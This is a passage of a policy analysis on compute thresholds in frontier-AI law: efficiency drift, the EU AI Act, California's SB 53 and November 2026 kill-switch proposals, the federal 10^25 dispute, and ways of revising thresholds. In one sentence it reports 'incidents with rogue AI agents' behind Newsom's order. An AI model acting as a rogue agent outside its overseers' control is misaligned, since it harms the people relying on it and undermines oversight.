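| Doubling every 16 months | 1.7× | 2.1 × 10^25 |
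| Doubling every 9 months | 2.5× | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Threefold a year | 3× | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Mertens and colleagues, broad exam | 3.2× | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| Mertens and colleagues, hard mathematics | 3.9× | 1.6 × 10^24 |

The last two rows extrapolate a trend measured only through late 2024, when developers were just starting to train models to reason. That training added much ability for little compute, so the actual drift since then has probably been larger, at least for the skills it improves. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the threshold drifts by a factor of nearly five in three years.

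Japan halved its weight threshold for regulating drones after six and a half years. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a training-compute threshold for AI would need to be halved about every seven and a half months to keep covering the same level of capability.

The arithmetic so far assumes that the law targets a fixed level of ability. If it targets the leading models instead, the threshold has to rise. Leading models are now at roughly 10^27 FLOPs, according to a figure in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, a December 2026 news report. A threshold above every public model, like Biden's, would have to be higher than that, while one that catches the same abilities would be 3.7 × 10^24. Because the two thresholds are now at least 270 times apart, anyone revising the number has to say which purpose it was meant to serve.

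Drift alone isn't a reason for a legislature to lower its threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 either. The 2023 figure was a guess about where danger might begin, and developers have since released many models above that level of ability without a catastrophe. State Senator Wiener argued for excluding models no larger than those already tested and found safe. By that argument, the threshold can rise as stronger models pass. It stops rising when one fails, and in September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber danger. A sensible revision would use both the efficiency gain and the test results, though the compute figures for the models concerned are mostly secret.

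### What governments have done to the AI lines

A threshold set by executive order can be revoked by the next president. President Biden's order lasted 448 days. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept the order's stopgap figure of 10^26, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The revocation was not based on new evidence about compute. CSIS describes the administration's policy since then as focused on winning the AI race, chiefly against China, and on removing regulation it considers burdensome.

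New York replaced its definition with California's in March 2026, about three months after the governor signed the law and nine months before it was due to take effect. This gave companies one definition to follow instead of two, but New York gave up its clause on distilled models, which was its only means of regulating small models trained using large ones.

A shared threshold makes compliance easier but later changes harder. New York, Illinois and a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act all use California's 10^26 compute threshold, so the first state to change its number would no longer match the others. The Reason Foundation warned of a patchwork if five or ten more states wrote their own definitions, and pointed to a Michigan bill that ignores compute and covers any company that spent $100 million in a year, with at least $5 million on a single model.

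The EU's legislators expected the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations to become outdated. Article 51 lets the Commission amend it by a delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself and Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an amendment. As of August 2026, the threshold had not changed. At a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the capability that took 10^25 operations when negotiators agreed on the act in December 2023 now takes about 3.7 × 10^23. The Commission can still designate individual models below the threshold, which partly addresses the problem.

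California came close to giving an official the same power. As it stood in July 2025, SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The committee's September 2025 analysis lists the removal of that power among several concessions to the bill's opponents. Other concessions raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped models below the compute threshold from the bill. The fivefold increase in the revenue threshold shows how quickly a number can change before enactment, when changing it takes only an amendment to the bill.

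The legislature replaced the attorney general's power with a yearly review by the Department of Technology. A state register of agency reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the review with no end date. The legislature is free to ignore the department's reports, but it foresaw why it might need them. In the State of California statute, it found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

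### California's November 2026 recommendations

On September 18, 2026, after a run of incidents with rogue AI agents, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the order revived the idea of a "kill switch," which was part of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. Four outside experts advised the Government Operations Agency, and the state released their report on November 18.

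The Governor of California presented the change as a shift from company-written to state-written standards. Developers would have to undergo independent testing at every stage from training to deployment and show that they could shut a model down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to design its own successor without human input.

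Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story, lists further proposals. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. The state would license auditors and might assign them to developers so that they wouldn't depend on the companies they audit. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.

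That disclosure would make the number of operations used for automated research a new regulated quantity. That number would be a poor guide to any single model, but unlike training compute, it might give an early sign that a company's progress is about to speed up.

The recommendations mostly change developers' duties rather than the threshold, but heavier duties make the threshold matter more. Under SB 53, a developer wrongly caught by the 10^26 threshold wrote a short report. Under these proposals, it would pay for outside testing throughout a model's life. The governor's announcement also promises baseline standards for "all AI developers." Taken literally, that means those standards would need no threshold, and small firms would lose the protection it gives them.

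Legislators returned on December 7, and Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 the same day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a blog post that goes through the bill's text, reports that it would lower the model threshold to 10^25 and add evaluators who work inside the companies. The bill was introduced 25 days before the department's first advice on the threshold was due. If it passes, California will no longer match New York and Illinois.

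A second bill from that day, SB 27, would limit how much of its computing power a developer may use for AI research and could impose speed limits on new capabilities. The government would decide how those limits change over time. Mowshowitz, who supports both bills, thinks SB 27 could seriously slow progress and says that is its purpose.

### The federal dispute over 10^25

Anthropic (2026) had recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations in June, in a framework for federal and state legislation. Duties would apply to companies that develop models whose training takes more than that and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic noted that the compute test may become outdated if dangerous models can be trained with fewer operations, and that it may then make sense to add a threshold based on capabilities.

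In October a bill was circulating in Congress that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, described as written by Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes a post in which Sacks asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley."

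The following month Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). The principles included required risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to EconoTimes, Sacks replied on November 30 that a 10^25 cutoff was about 100 times below the leading models and that better-funded companies could absorb the costs more easily than smaller ones.

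Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small developers. Suppose the duties cost $2 million per model. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, so compliance would add 14 percent. A run of 10^27 costs about $1.4 billion, so compliance would add 0.14 percent. If the duties were as heavy as Amodei's, a 10^25 compute threshold with no other test would be a bad rule for small developers.

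Anthropic's June framework also has a second test, which a developer meets by spending $1 billion on research or earning $500 million a year from AI. A startup that spends $14 million on a training run is far below the spending threshold and would be exempt until it reached the revenue threshold. The small developers in Sacks's objection would also be exempt under the draft in Congress if it includes the same test. The objection is strong if the draft lacks that test or sets much lower thresholds.

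The word "eventually" is partly justified even for the second test, because a fixed revenue threshold will also cover a growing share of a growing industry unless someone raises it. A company that earns $65 million from AI and doubles that revenue every year passes $500 million in about three years, though by then it is hardly small.

The company test is so demanding that the compute figure has little effect on which companies the law covers. Any firm that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can afford many $14 million runs. The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 mostly determines which of the large companies' models are subject to duties. It could affect many models, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26.

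The 100-fold gap to the frontier matters if the law is meant for the leading developers, but it is a weaker argument against a law aimed at dangerous abilities. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 10^25 operations in late 2026 can do what would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 in 2023, well above the line that Biden's executive order set for a next generation of models. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets a little over two years of these gains. More than three years have passed since the order, so by this measure Anthropic's threshold is still looser than Biden's was when it was issued.

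A federal definition would also affect California, because the California Department of Technology must generally align its recommendations with it. The choice between the 10^26 threshold in the Great American AI Act and the 10^25 threshold in the bill that Sacks attacked could therefore change California's law too.

### How each way of updating fails

LawAI, a legal research group, told California's expert panel in comments on the 2025 draft report that some threshold is necessary but any threshold will become obsolete. It concluded that lawmakers should make definitions quick and easy to update from the start. The table compares four ways of updating a threshold meant to track a fixed level of ability. It assumes a threefold yearly gain and shows how many times too high the threshold would be when it takes effect and just before the next revision.

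| Way of updating | Delay from evidence to new line | Error at the start | Error before the next revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, revised after five years | None | None | 243× |
| Number that halves every nine months, by statute, for five years | None | None | 2.4× |
| California's annual review, if the legislature acts every year | 19 months | 5.7× | 17× |
| Delegated power, used every year | 9 months | 2.3× | 6.8× |

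A fixed number gives companies the most certainty and costs the state nothing to maintain, but it fails without anyone noticing. The law treats a 249-gram drone the same way every year, and the same is true of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, although models trained with that many operations have become far more capable.

A statute could instead schedule the threshold to fall at the expected rate of progress, as tax laws adjust for inflation. No frontier AI law does this. In the table, the schedule assumes that efficiency doubles every nine months while it actually triples every year, yet after five years the threshold is off by a factor of only 2.4. The danger is a change of method, since a schedule based on pre-training efficiency would have missed reasoning training entirely. The schedule would also keep lowering the threshold if progress stalled, until it covered university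 projects.

Even with annual review, changing a threshold in California can take a long time. An ordinary bill that the legislature passes in 2027, after the department's first report, takes effect on January 1, 2028, 19 months after the department stopped taking comments. The calculation also assumes that the legislature acts on every report, and the Reason Foundation was unsure that the department could persuade it to act at all. A review can still help if it gives legislators a dated, public estimate of the drift, because they then have to explain why they left the threshold unchanged.

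An agency with delegated power can revise a threshold faster because it doesn't need a new law each time. The Commerce Department took only a year to replace the link-speed limit in its chip export rules after Nvidia designed around it. The nine months in the table allow six for drafting and three for objections, which is roughly the EU's procedure. The usual failure is that the agency doesn't use the power, as the Commission's record shows. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan expected that updating such criteria might be difficult even for a regulator with the authority to do it.

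Companies worry more about the opposite failure, in which an agency lowers the threshold on its own and brings hundreds of new firms under heavy duties without a vote. This helps explain why SB 53's opponents wanted to remove the attorney general's power to change the threshold. A legislature can reduce the risk by limiting the agency to a range, such as 10^24 to 10^26, or by requiring the agency to publish the calculation behind each change.

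The Center for Data Innovation proposes a threshold relative to the leading models. It wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The EU already defines high-impact capabilities relative to the leading models.

A relative threshold keeps pace with the most capable models, but it can stop covering models that are still dangerous. Suppose a law covered every model within five points of the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model that set the record would lose coverage after about four months, even though its abilities were unchanged and its weights might be on the internet. A developer's duties for a model would end when a competitor released a sufficiently better one. Keeping every model covered once it qualifies would fix this, but the list would grow each year, which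 the relative threshold was meant to prevent.

The other weakness is secrecy. The strongest models may be unreleased, and the developer with the best model would determine everyone else's threshold by publishing or withholding its scores.

An expiry date ends the threshold unless lawmakers renew it, which forces them to look at the number. How long should it run? If the yearly gain is r, a line becomes wrong by a factor of k after:

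t = ln k ÷ ln r

If the annual gain is threefold, a legislature that can tolerate a tenfold error should let the threshold expire after about two years, or after one year if it can tolerate only a threefold error.

Expiry works badly when lawmakers are deadlocked, because the whole rule then lapses over a disagreement about one number. The United States has had no federal reporting duty based on training compute since Biden's order ended, and the gap has lasted longer than the order did. Lawmakers might also renew the old number without discussion. A safer version keeps the duties in force and lets only the number expire, with a stated fallback such as the scheduled number described above.

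In the EU, the Commission may amend the 10^25 threshold for five years from August 2024, and that period renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. If the Commission never acts, the threshold stays the same.
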